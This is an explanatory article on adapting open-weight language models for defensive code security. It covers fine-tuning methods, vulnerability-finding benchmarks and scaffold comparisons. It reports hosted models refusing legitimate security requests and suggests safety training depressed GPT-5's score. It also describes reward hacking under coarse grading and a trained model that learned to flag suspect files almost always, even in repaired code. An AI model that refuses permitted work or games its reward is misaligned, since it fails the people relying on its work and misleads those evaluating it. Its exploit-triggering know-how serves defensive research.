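# Fine-tuning open-weight models for defensive software security

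## What adapting an open model for security work involves

Large language models can read and write code, and security teams use them to look for and repair flaws in software. Some of these models are available for anyone to download. A team can train a downloaded model further on security tasks before using it, a step known as fine-tuning.

The files hold the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines an open-weight model as one that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's parameters are kept private. Closed models are hosted, meaning that customers send text to the developer's service and get text back. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight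 models, and Anthropic's Claude models are hosted.

Users can run an open-weight model on private machines and adapt it, and no supplier can change or retire their copy. The developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, block users or recall the model. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, performed about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier.

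### Why some organisations keep their code in-house

Reviewing code with a hosted model means sending the code to the provider. Nohl writes in *Beyond Fable* that many buyers of security tests refuse to do this, particularly in finance, government and critical infrastructure. They worry about confidentiality and data residency (the country where their data is stored), and a contract with the provider only partly addresses either concern. The code behind a bank's payments or a power grid's controls contains trade secrets and details of internal systems, and a list of its unrepaired flaws would be as useful to an attacker as to the owner. But Nohl is an executive at a security group that carries out such reviews, and is describing what clients want, which may not be what the law requires of them.

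Running a model locally does not always keep all data on site. In Nohl's test, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B read the source code on a laptop while a hosted model planned the review and merged the findings. The source code stayed on the laptop, but file names, database layouts and lists of software components still went to the cloud, and these can reveal a good deal about a system's design. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists reasons besides secrecy for adopting open models, including cost and the ability to audit and modify them.

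### Prompts, scaffolds and weights

The easiest way to adapt a model is to word the request well. In *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026) gave models a piece of code and asked whether it had a vulnerability, yes or no. Asking without examples is called "zero-shot" prompting, and including a few solved examples before the question is called "few-shot" prompting. Neither method changes the model, so each new request has to include the same instructions and examples again.

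A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the task and checks the output. *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) starts from about the simplest one possible, a single agent with a task description and a command line. It then adds parts such as a tool that edits an exact block of lines, or a guard that interrupts the model after it repeats a command three times. The paper calls this a "harness", which is common usage, but the word has an older and quite different meaning in fuzzing, so "scaffold" is the safer term.

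Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it requires access to them, which open-weight models provide. It also usually requires specialised processors (GPUs). The result is specific to one base model, the released model from which the training started. When a better base model comes out, the team has to decide whether to train again.

### How training changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects questions with good answers, such as a function and an explanation of its flaw. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the good answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The answers often come from a stronger "teacher" model. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared two ways of obtaining them. In one, the teacher attempts each case eight times unaided,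 and a filter keeps the attempts that identify the right cause. In the other, the teacher is told the flaw and explains it. The unaided attempts made better training material, because explanations written from a known answer tended to include invented details. With either method, the model trains only on right answers and gets no practice at telling them from wrong ones, which is a problem when the flawed and repaired versions of a function differ by a single line.

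Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of values trained during fine-tuning and the memory required. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original matrix W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to it, giving W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With a "rank" of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, LoRA adjusts 65,536. B starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as its developer released it. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the trained addition took up about 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if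 it is applied to all the layers, but falls behind when the data exceed what the small matrices can store. Those experiments used mathematics and general instructions, so they are encouraging but indirect evidence for security work.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade attempts but no example answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program does the grading, for example by checking a sum or running code. A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempted patches pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The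 two successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Lbath and colleagues had this problem with Gemma-4-E4B, a small model that could repair fewer than 5% of the vulnerabilities in their main test before training. It had made no significant gain after 3,584 training attempts. The larger Gemma-4-31B improved from 45.5% to 57.5% after 384 attempts.

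Trainers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning and then use reinforcement learning, often with LoRA in both stages, as *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The supervised stage makes the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed. But Li and colleagues found that a model given too much supervised training explores less and gains less from the second stage. The gains can also be small. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to judge whether code was vulnerable. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 54.5%, largely because it learned to use its code-search tool and to write reports in the right form. GRPO on the verdict alone then raised its accuracy to 56.7%.

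### One flaw, four jobs

A hypothetical C program reads contact cards from a file. Each card starts with the length of a name, followed by the name. The parser, which turns the file's bytes into usable data, sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the name. It then copies in as many bytes as the stated length, without checking whether that length exceeds 64. A longer name overwrites whatever is next to that space in memory.

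In an **audit**, the model reads the code and reports what looks wrong. To be correct, it must identify the copy and the missing comparison, and report that this flaw is gone from the repaired version. Automatic grading needs an answer key, usually a dataset drawn from CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. If the key only labels code "vulnerable" or "safe", a model that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason gets full marks. Li and colleagues found that this kind of grading overstates performance. Using it as a training reward raises the score without improving the analysis, a failure known as reward hacking. Matching the type of weakness against CWE, the standard list of such types, is stricter, but some types are subtypes of others, so two defensible labels can fail to match. Li and colleagues favour having a second model compare the stated cause with the known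 one, which makes the grade depend on the quality of the second model.

The surrounding code also matters. If the function that calls the parser already rejects names longer than 64 bytes, the copy is harmless, but a model given only the parser may well flag it as a vulnerability.

Security researchers measure false alarms and missed flaws separately. True positives (TP) are reports of real flaws, false positives (FP) are reports of flaws that do not exist, and false negatives (FN) are real flaws that nobody reported. Then:

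Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If a program contains 20 flaws and an audit produces 50 reports, 10 of them right, precision is 10/50, or 20%, and recall is 10/20, or 50%. Sultana and colleagues note that a detector tuned for precision may miss vulnerabilities, while one tuned for recall may overwhelm its users with false positives. Many papers combine the two measures in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 29% here and does not show which kind of error is more common. Outside a benchmark, a team can calculate precision by checking its reports, but it can only estimate recall because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Precision also depends on how rare flaws are in the code.

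**Fuzzing.** A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) traces the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed random characters to another program. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. A parser inside a library cannot run by itself, so it needs a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to it. A language model can help write the harness. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs handwritten harnesses for more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026).

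An overrun of a few bytes may not crash the program. Testers therefore build it with a sanitizer, which adds checks that force a crash when the program touches memory it should not (*NIFuzz*, 2025). A correct answer is a "proof of vulnerability", an input that triggers such a crash in the card parser. A machine can check it without an answer key by running the program on that input again. However, *Orion* (2025) warns that a poor harness can cause spurious crashes by misusing the code under test, and that the program may crash some distance from the defect.

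**Patching.** The repair is a line or two of code that compares the number with 64 and rejects the card if it is larger. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual automatic check, which compiles the patched program, reruns the proof of vulnerability to see that it no longer works, and runs the project's tests to see that nothing else has broken. The paper calls a patch that passes "plausible", because it may still be wrong. For example, deleting the code that reads names would also stop the crash, and the check would accept that patch if no test covers names. For that reason, the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for autonomous security systems, reviewed patches by hand.

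A patch can also block one route to a flaw and leave another open, and *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) observes that checks based on replaying inputs can miss this. In *P2Patch* (2026), which covered 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, in 41% of runs an automated attacker got round patches that had already passed. Better graders help, such as the one Lbath and colleagues used during training, which also tested each patch against variants of the original crashing input and checked that the project's ordinary sample inputs still ran. Even so, a passed check is good evidence that a patch works but does not prove it.

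**Secure refactoring** restructures code so that a mistake cannot recur. A programmer who forgot to compare the length of a name with the space reserved for it may have forgotten the same check for addresses and phone numbers. The team might route all copying through one routine that checks the size of each space and rejects anything larger, or rewrite the parser in a language such as Rust, whose ordinary code does not allow such overruns.

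A correct refactor has to remove the whole class of flaw and leave the program's legitimate behaviour unchanged. Automated tools can check the removal fairly well. An analysis tool can search for copies that bypass the new routine, and Rust's compiler enforces many of the rules. It is harder to establish that legitimate behaviour is unchanged. A tool can run the old and new versions on the same files and compare the results, but two versions that agree on a million files may still differ on the next one. They should also differ on overlong names, so somebody has to decide which differences are intended.

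### Where opinions divide

People who work on these tasks disagree about whether fine-tuning is the right way to improve at them. Some want to specialise a model and run it in-house because they think a modest open-weight model with the right training can do useful security work without the code leaving the organisation. Others would rather improve the tooling, since a good scaffold works with any model, while a fine-tuned model becomes outdated along with its base model. A more sceptical group distrusts fine-tuned detectors altogether and suspects that many have learned how vulnerable code tends to look in a dataset rather than what makes it vulnerable. Others worry mainly that attackers can download the same weights, apply the same training and look for flaws to exploit, such as a missing length check.

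## The case for specialised models run in-house

Most security jobs are narrow, and supporters of specialised models argue that a small model needs to be good at only one of them. A company that rents a large general model to look for missing length checks is also paying for its ability to write essays and solve equations. If a program can check the small model's answers, the trainer can also use reinforcement learning. Supporters expect such a model to rival much larger hosted ones at its own task and to be cheap enough to run on every change to the code, on a machine the company owns.

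Cisco, the US networking company, makes this case for Antares, a family of models it released in July 2026. The company says in its launch statement that compact models could help universities, public bodies and smaller security teams, which may not be able to afford large models for this work.

Hosted models can also refuse to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the head of a development team, says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests. According to the letter, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models failed to help it respond to an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI. A team that runs its own copy of a model does not depend on a provider's view of which requests look dangerous.

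### Training a small model to find vulnerable files

Antares handles one step of an audit. An analyst picks a type of weakness from the CWE list, and the model searches a repository (all the files of a software project) for files that contain it. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2. All three Antares models start from IBM's Granite 4.0 models, and the team intends the larger two for laptops and single-GPU machines.

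Cisco already had a security model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which can classify weaknesses and reason about security reports. But Vijay and colleagues point out that models of this kind cannot navigate a repository or run commands. In a general test of tool use, the related Foundation-Sec-8B scored zero on multi-step tasks, while Antares-1B scored 41%.

Antares works through a command line. It can list folders, search for text and read files, but it cannot change files or run the program it is examining. It receives the output of each command before choosing the next. It can issue up to 15 commands, and then it should either submit a list of suspect files or report that it found nothing. Given the contact-card program and a description of memory overruns, it might search for every place where the code copies bytes, open the matching files, and submit the parser as a suspect file.

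The Granite models scored almost zero on this task before training. The team first trained them on supervised examples. About 72% of these taught security reasoning, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the teacher. Recorded searches through repositories made up 15%, and the rest were general research tasks. The team also added a training objective that pushes the model to represent similar kinds of output, such as folder listings from different projects, in similar ways. This mattered most for the smallest model, which scored 0.108 after the supervised stage with the objective and 0.021 without it.

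The next stage used GRPO. Each task consisted of a repository with a known flaw and a list of the files that contained it. A program rewarded the model for naming the right files, using its tools correctly, exploring the repository before answering and submitting any answer. It subtracted points for file names that did not exist. The stage ran on one machine with eight H100 data-centre GPUs.

Most of the improvement had already come from the supervised stage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GRPO raised the 350M model from 0.108 to 0.135, the 1B model from 0.188 to 0.209 and the 3B model from 0.198 to 0.223. It also made results vary less between runs. After GRPO, the 350M and 1B models used almost 90% of their commands for text searches and submitted more files. The 3B model used more of its commands for reading and submitted fewer files, more of which were correct.

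### Why a score of 0.135 can beat larger models

These scores come from the Vulnerability Localization Benchmark, or VLoc Bench, which the same Cisco group built. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 published flaws from 290 repositories. For each flaw, the correct answer is the set of code files that the developers changed to fix it, with a median of three files. The model gets the repository as it stood just before the fix and a general description of the type of weakness, but no hint about the particular flaw.

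The score, File F1, is the ordinary F1 measure applied to lists of files. If a fix changed three files and the model submits two, one of them correct, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and File F1 is 0.4. A list with no correct files scores 0, and so does an empty list. The benchmark averages this score over all 500 tasks.

The table combines the scores with Priyanshu and colleagues' breakdown of how each model's attempts ended. The ranges for GPT-5.5 cover two reasoning-effort settings.

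| Model | File F1 | Exactly the right files | At least one right file | Submitted nothing | Submitted nothing on repaired code (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.221–0.229 | 10% | 36% | 16% | 19–28% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 10% | 37% | 2% | 3% |
| Antares-1B | 0.209 | 10% | 38% | 1% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 9% | 30% | 29% | 58% |
| Antares-350M | 0.135 | 4% | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.091 | 5% | 13% | 70% | 75% |

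Antares-3B came close to GPT-5.5, and Antares-350M, the smallest Antares model, beat Qwen3.5-122B, which has about 350 times as many parameters. But a score of 0.135 is still low, and Antares-350M named no correct file in 72% of the tasks.

The test was hard for every model. In 38.4% of the tasks, none of the 27 models named a right file. The average score fell from 0.598 in repositories under 100 kilobytes to 0.058 in those over 10 megabytes, which make up nearly half of the test. Antares-1B scored 0.843 in the smallest repositories, though there were only 20 of them. Some of the difficulty comes from how the benchmark poses the tasks. A model searching for "improper input validation" in a large program may find a real weakness of that type other than the one in the answer key, and a fix may touch files that few people would call vulnerable.

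Antares-350M beat larger models mostly because it submitted answers more often. Qwen3.5-122B submitted nothing in 70% of the tasks, usually because it had used up its 15 commands. When it did answer, it named at least one correct file 45% of the time, against 28% for Antares-350M, and it got more tasks exactly right. The small model's gain is real, because a tool that finishes is more useful than one that does not. But the model had learned more about working within the benchmark's limits than about recognising vulnerable code, and a general model with better instructions might gain some of the same advantage. Refusals may have held back other models. GPT-5 scored 0.048, below the smaller GPT-5 Mini at 0.098, and Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that safety training is part of the reason.

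The same training left Antares very poor at recognising clean code. The second half of VLoc Bench presents each repository after its flaw has been fixed, so the correct response is to submit nothing. Antares-1B named suspect files in 99% of these repositories and Antares-3B in 97%, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2. Every repository in Antares's GRPO training contained a flaw, and the reward discouraged the model from reporting none, so the training did little to teach it when to submit nothing.

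This half of the test overstates the accuracy of models that run out of commands, because it counts giving no answer as correct. Some of the files that Antares named may have contained other flaws. Even so, when a model reports a problem 99% of the time, its reports give an analyst almost no information about whether one exists. SecurityWeek's *Cisco Launches Low-Cost AI Models for Source Code Security* presented Antares at its launch as a design with few false positives, but later benchmark results contradict that. Antares is better suited to cases where an analyst already has reason to think a flaw is present, perhaps from a published advisory, and wants to know where to look first.

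### What a search costs

Price is Antares's clearest advantage. Vijay and colleagues ran all 500 tasks through Antares-3B in about 15 minutes on one rented H100, for less than a dollar. GLM-5.2 took about 50 minutes and cost $12.50 through an online service, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. SecurityWeek reports that Antares was 15.2 times cheaper than GLM-5.2 and 172 times cheaper than GPT-5.5, which implies a cost of about 82 cents for the full set.

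The Antares figure is based on a GPU that is always busy, running 16 searches at once. A company that paid for a GPU around the clock but used it for only one hour a day would pay about 24 times as much per search. The 500 tasks would then cost roughly $20, still far less than with GPT-5.5 but more than with GLM-5.2.

Hosted models also do better when they can run more commands. In May 2026, Vijay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, with no limit on commands. It scored 0.284, higher than any Antares model, and cost about $1,658. Antares-3B improved only to 0.235 with tuned instructions and 25 commands. So the 3B model rivals a hosted model when both are limited to 15 commands, but falls behind one with no limit. Newer hosted models have since overtaken both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

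The low price matters most to a company that searches all the time. Cisco supplies Antares with a program that can search a repository for many types of weakness in one run. If a company checked 100 repositories for 50 types every night, the 5,000 searches would cost about $1,410 a night with GPT-5.5 and $8 with Antares. But if Antares-1B behaved as it did on the benchmark, nearly all of those searches would return suspect files, about three each. Staff would have about 15,000 files to review each day, and their time would cost far more than the searches.

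### How much training adds to a larger model

Two other projects started from much larger open-weight models. Both published the base model's score next to the trained model's, which makes it easier to tell what the training added.

In October 2026, the security company Cantina released apex-flash-1, a version of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page lists 320 billion parameters for the base model, of which 18 billion are active at a time. The model therefore needs little computation for its size, but all the parameters still have to fit in memory. Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026) gives a requirement of about 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so running the model in-house takes a server with several large GPUs. Le Fil IA is a French news service that publishes machine-written summaries, and it took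 its figures from MarkTechPost's article on the release.

Cantina used GRPO with LoRA at rank 256, and trained some of the original weights in full. The training set had 150 tasks, made from three versions each of 50 real vulnerabilities. The model could read the source code in two of the versions but not in the third. Access-control mistakes, such as letting one user reach another's account, made up 72% of the cases, and accounting or rounding errors made up another 18%. These flaws rarely crash a program, so a sanitizer would not catch them. They are useful to include because much of this research focuses on memory errors.

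Cantina then ran each model once on 60 tasks from 20 cases that it had kept out of training. According to Le Fil IA, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| apex-flash-1 | 40 of 60 | $2.38 | $0.06 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (its base) | 36 of 60 | $4.56 | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 High | 43 of 60 | $74.68 | $1.74 |

Four extra tasks out of 60 could easily be luck. The best case for Cantina is that apex-flash-1 solved all 36 tasks its base solved, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance of all four favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8. Researchers usually want less than 1 in 20 before they rule out luck. Any other split gives weaker evidence. For example, if apex-flash-1 solved eight tasks that its base missed, and missed four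 that its base solved, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

The small number of cases weakens the evidence further. A model that understands a flaw in one version of a task has a good chance of solving the other versions. If the four extra successes came from only two cases, they are equivalent to two coin tosses, and the odds of such a one-sided result arising by chance rise from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2.

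If all 60 tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference in success rates is √(0.667 × 0.333/60 + 0.6 × 0.4/60), or about 0.088. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from about 11 percentage points worse to 24 points better. If the three versions of a case always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent results, and the interval would run from 23 points worse to 36 points better. The three-task gap between apex-flash-1 and Opus 5 is just as uncertain, so the test does not show that the hosted model is better or that the open one has caught up.

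The difference in price is much harder to attribute to chance, since the Opus run cost 31 times as much. The untrained base model cost only $4.56, so about 97% of the saving came from choosing GLM-5.3-Flash. Cantina's training then roughly halved the remaining cost, perhaps because the trained model needs fewer steps. A company that runs such searches every day would welcome that reduction even if the trained model were no more accurate. However, Cantina recommends using apex-flash-1 as a worker under a larger model that plans the job. If the larger model is hosted, some information about the code may still leave the company.

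OpenAegis offers much stronger evidence that training can improve a model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, trained it to produce proofs of vulnerability, write patches and answer security questions. They tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Wang, Shi and colleagues built CyberGym from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The model receives a project's code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The grader runs that input, x, on the program before and after the developers' fix:

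pass(x) = crash(before, x) AND NOT crash(after, x)

The second condition rejects inputs that crash the program for some unrelated reason.

Training on tasks like these requires many pairs of working programs, one from before a fix and one from after. Yang and colleagues took the easiest pairs from ARVO, a public collection of such pairs. For some flaws found by Google's OSS-Fuzz service, they knew only which change had introduced the flaw, so they searched the project's history for the change that removed it.

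An ordinary CVE record is harder to use because it mostly gives a range of affected versions and a type of weakness. The team used the range to find the fix, then built the program from the code before and after it. They then discarded cases that existing models could solve straight away. When the developers' note on the fix had too little detail to serve as a task description, a language model wrote a better one.

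GLM-5.2 acted as the teacher, using a general written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. With the procedure, it solved 46.5% of CyberGym tasks in 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in an hour without it. The team kept only the attempts that passed the check and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on 256 GPUs. The resulting model, OpenAegis, does not need the written procedure.

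OpenAegis solved 58.1% of tasks on the first attempt, with a limit of one hour per task. Using the same scaffold, its base model solved 29.6%, GLM-5.2 solved 43.3%, and Kimi K2.7, another large open-weight model, solved 51.7%. The 28.5-point gain over the base model is far too large to be due to chance on a test of this size. OpenAegis also built programs with a sanitizer 1,795 times across the test, compared with 155 for the base model, and was less likely to submit one guess after another.

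The 58.1% score depends partly on the scaffold, which summarises the work so far when the model's memory is nearly full. Without that feature, OpenAegis solved 52.1%, about the same as Kimi K2.7. The training data and CyberGym both draw on OSS-Fuzz, so training and test cases could overlap. In describing how they collected their data, Yang and colleagues don't mention removing CyberGym's cases. If some of the test flaws were in the training set, the score would overstate how well the model handles new ones.

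The comparison also includes no hosted model, so it does not show that OpenAegis rivals one. Yang and colleagues trained three skills but tested only the ability to trigger a flaw, which is also useful to attackers. They leave a rigorous evaluation of patching and question answering to future work, so a team that wants patches has no evidence yet that OpenAegis writes good ones.

### What outsiders have tested

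All of these results come from the models' developers. Cisco built both Antares and VLoc Bench, and Cantina wrote the tasks on which it tested apex-flash-1. Aikido, another security company, has released a specialised model called Altar-1, which Le Fil IA reports found 60.4% of the flaws in the company's own set of 32 CVEs. Developers tend to build tests that measure what their model is for. That is reasonable, but it makes a good score more likely and leaves open how the model would do on somebody else's code.

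OpenAegis's developers ran their own test, but they at least used a benchmark that other people had built. Cisco also tested Antares on SWE-Bench Verified, an established set of ordinary software bugs, where the task was to find the files that needed changing. Antares-3B scored 66.5%, close to the 68.6% of CodeScout-14B, a larger model trained specifically for that task. This suggests that Antares learned to search code in general and did not merely adapt to Cisco's own benchmark. The result is little evidence of whether Antares can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

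Outsiders cannot repeat Antares's best result, because Cisco has not released the 3B model. Cisco's launch statement promised it "soon", but the technical report says that the company is keeping it for internal use. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reported that Cisco would offer the two smaller models to users it verifies as defenders. The model card from Foundation AI, the Cisco group behind Antares, says that staff review each request by hand. For now, the best Antares model that an organisation can run on its own machines is the 1B, which scored 0.209. The launch statement quotes two outside academics who praise Antares but give no measurements of their own. Anyone can download and test apex-flash-1, which has a permissive licence.

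Specialised models start from general open-weight models. AISI, a government tester, measured a lag of four to seven months for these models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. A better base model gives the next specialised model a better start, but it may also match the previous one without any special training.

Microsoft has applied the same idea to MDASH, its hosted system for finding vulnerabilities. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* describes a specialised model that handles up to 90% of the system's tasks and leaves the hardest ones to GPT-5.4. Microsoft reports a cost saving of 50% over its previous best combination and a score of 96% on CyberGym, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek. That score counts any crash, so it is not comparable with OpenAegis's 58.1%. The design supports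 the argument that a cheap specialised model can handle most tasks. But a company that copied it with an open-weight model would still need a stronger model for the hardest tasks, and the strongest general models are hosted.

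## The case for better tooling around a general model

A model that audits code needs a scaffold, whether or not the model is specialised. Advocates of better tooling think the scaffold accounts for most of the result, so they believe an organisation should use the best available open-weight model without fine-tuning it and put its effort into the scaffold.

In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Provos calls the discovery of vulnerabilities "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". In a program with thousands of files, much of the difficulty is deciding where to look. A scaffold can help by going through the files one at a time, or by listing every point where outside data enters. It can then give the model a short piece of code and the functions that call it. In the contact-card example, the model would see both the parser and its caller, and could tell whether anything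 rejects long names. Afterwards the scaffold can test the answer by asking again, searching the code for a check the model overlooked, or running the program.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, measured how much narrowing the search helps models find flaws. It tested five models on two flaws, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, that Anthropic had presented as discoveries of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations. Each model had eight attempts. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 put the right flaw first and explained it in two of its eight attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus never did. Given only the faulty function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 succeeded all eight times and Qwen six times.

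But Semgrep already knew which function to extract. A real scaffold has to find that function on its own, and it will show the model thousands of harmless ones in the process. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* describes a more realistic attempt that used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a standard procedure for reviewing code in chunks.

### Planning in the cloud, reading on a laptop

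Nohl's June 2026 study for the security firm SRLabs applied the idea to private code. It covered two working applications, a financial dashboard with about 150 source files and a voting application called Voqua with about 85. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 as the hosted model and accessed GLM-5, which has open weights, through its developer's service. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26b ran on a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory. All four models worked from the same 600-line guide to security reviews.

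For the two local models, a hosted Claude model planned the review from metadata alone, such as file names and the database layout. It wrote six narrow tasks, each listing the exact files to read and searches to run. Each local model carried out the tasks on the source code and interpreted the output of ordinary scanning tools. A hosted model then merged the results into a report.

| Model | Financial app, one prompt | Financial app, several prompts | Voting app |
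|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 28 | 54 (49 without duplicates) | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not run | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma4-26b | 12 | 17 | not run |

Nohl warns that these are raw counts of findings, not validated flaws. Penetration testers and a team of developers looked at the quality of the findings, but Nohl gives no figure for how many were real. Qwen's 49 findings against Claude's 43 therefore don't show that Qwen is the better auditor. There is no one-prompt result for Qwen, so its gain from splitting the work is unknown.

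The severity ratings make the doubling look less impressive. Claude's findings rose from 22 to 43, but the number it rated critical or high rose only from 9 to 11. GLM-5's count of critical and high findings fell from 11 to 10. Most of the extra findings were of medium severity. Gemma gained the fewest findings overall, but its critical and high ones rose from 3 to 8. The models assigned these ratings themselves, and Nohl found Qwen's inflated in at least one case. Still, the pattern suggests that larger models find most of the serious problems without much guidance and that small ones need it.

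Splitting the work into separate tasks can also cause a model to miss a flaw. Qwen missed a place where the application logged bank identifiers, because the file was in one task and the check for logging was in another. Qwen also gave a low rating to a flaw that exposed ballot results without a login, while GLM-5 rated it critical. The four models reported 53 categories of vulnerability across both applications, but only two categories appeared in all four models' results. Nohl concludes that a second model is worth running even if it is much smaller, and a scaffold that accepts any model makes that easy.

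The study partly addresses the complaint that hosted models refuse security work. Claude Fable 5, which has strict limits on cyber tasks, planned the reviews and merged the findings without refusing. But the choice of planner changed what Qwen found. Fable's plans led Qwen to the known flaws that the team used as a test. Plans from Claude Opus 4.8 led it to more flaws, including some critical ones, but it missed some of the known ones.

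The pipeline therefore still depends on a hosted model, and metadata leaves the owner's machines. The draft findings, which amount to a list of unrepaired flaws, leave too, because the hosted model uses them to write the report. Nohl thinks GLM-5 could do the whole job on the owner's machines, except that it cited output files from scanning tools that did not exist.

### The same model in two scaffolds

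*We have Mythos at Home* (Semgrep, June 2026) shows more clearly what a scaffold adds. Semgrep tested how well the models found insecure direct object references (IDORs) in real open-source applications with known IDORs, and scored them by F1. An application has this flaw if it accepts an identifier, such as a customer number, and returns the record without checking that the person asking may see it.

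Every model got the same prompt, with a search strategy and some advice on what IDORs look like. The open-weight models ran in a simple scaffold. Semgrep's own pipeline first listed the application's endpoints (the addresses where it accepts requests) and pointed the model at the relevant code.

| Model | Scaffold | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's pipeline | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's pipeline | 53% |
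| GLM-5.2 | Simple | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| MiniMax M3 | Simple | 23% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Simple | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (Semgrep's assumption) | 20% |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | Simple | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Simple | 17% |

Semgrep's headline was that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code, at about 17 cents per flaw found. (Semgrep's text gives Claude Code 32%, which matches neither row of the table.) The GPT-5.5 results matter more here because its score rose from 20% in a general coding scaffold to 61% in Semgrep's pipeline, with no change to its weights.

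The choice of model also mattered, as GLM-5.2 scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek V4 in the same simple scaffold. Semgrep did not run GLM-5.2 in its own pipeline, so the test did not cover the combination that advocates of tooling recommend, an unmodified open model in a strong scaffold. Semgrep sells the winning pipeline, and it cautions that the results come from one task, one dataset and one run.

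eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) calls the result a narrow win and sets it beside a test by Graphistry, another software company. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security exercises there, and Claude Opus in Graphistry's own scaffold solved 35. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so that gap can't be credited to either one.

### AISLE's claim to match Mythos

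AISLE, a start-up in Prague, sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. In June 2026 its chief scientist, Fort, claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system matches Mythos at finding zero-days (flaws that a program's maintainers do not yet know about). He did not claim the same for writing attacks. Fort attributed the result to "the system over the model" and said that the system can run on models derived from open ones, on a customer's own hardware.

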